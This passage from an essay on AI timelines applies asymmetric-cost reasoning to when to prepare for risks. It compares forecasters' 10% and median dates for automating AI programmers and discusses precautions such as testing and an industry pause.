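Manheim also argued that a 1-in-11 chance of a huge industry could be worth investing in. The same reasoning applies to dangers. Preparing for an event makes sense when its probability times the harm of being unprepared exceeds the cost of preparing. The harm must be more than five times the cost at the 20% probability from the two-class example, and more than about 1.7 times the cost at 59%. If the harm is more than five times the cost, a discount that cuts the probability by two-thirds, from 59% to 20%, doesn't change the decision to prepare.

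The same holds for deadlines. Suppose each month of being ready too early does harm a, and each month of being ready too late does harm b. Delaying readiness by a month avoids a if the event has not yet come and adds b if it has. The expected harms balance when the chance that the event has already come is a / (a + b). If being late is as bad as being early, that chance is 50%, so the date to plan for is the median. If being late is nine times as bad, the chance is 10%, so the date to plan for is the one with only a 10% chance of the event coming sooner.

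In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues each gave such dates for an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. The table also shows the later date a sceptic would get in each case by dividing the time remaining by 0.65.

| Forecaster | 10% date | 10% date, stretched | Median date | Median date, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 | July 2028 |
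| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | April 2027 | January 2029 | May 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | November 2027 | January 2030 | November 2031 |

The three forecasters' medians are more than two years apart, but their 10% dates are within five months of each other. The discount moves the medians by eight to 22 months and the 10% dates by three to five. Someone mainly worried about being caught unprepared would plan for 2027 whichever forecaster they trusted, with or without the discount. The forecasters had already accounted for progress being slower than AI 2027 predicted, so applying the discount probably counts that slowness twice. In November they also moved their forecasts earlier.

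The formula favours waiting when acting too early does more harm than acting too late. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is an example, because a country that stops too soon runs short of radiologists for years, while one that stops too late has some to spare. If stopping too early does three times as much harm, the right time to stop is the date by which AI is 75% likely to have taken over the work, which is well after the median. Hinton's forecast did not come true on time, but his advice would have been poor even if the forecast had been a reasonable median.

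For AI, the loss from acting too early depends on the precaution. It is fairly small for testing models more thoroughly or tightening security a year too soon. It would be large for the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want if the danger turned out to be ten years off, and people who agree on every date in the table can still disagree about the pause. A later date can also change which preparations are worth making. Rethink Priorities reasoned that if cultured meat was decades away, donors should build up the academic field and government support for it rather than pay for research prizes now.
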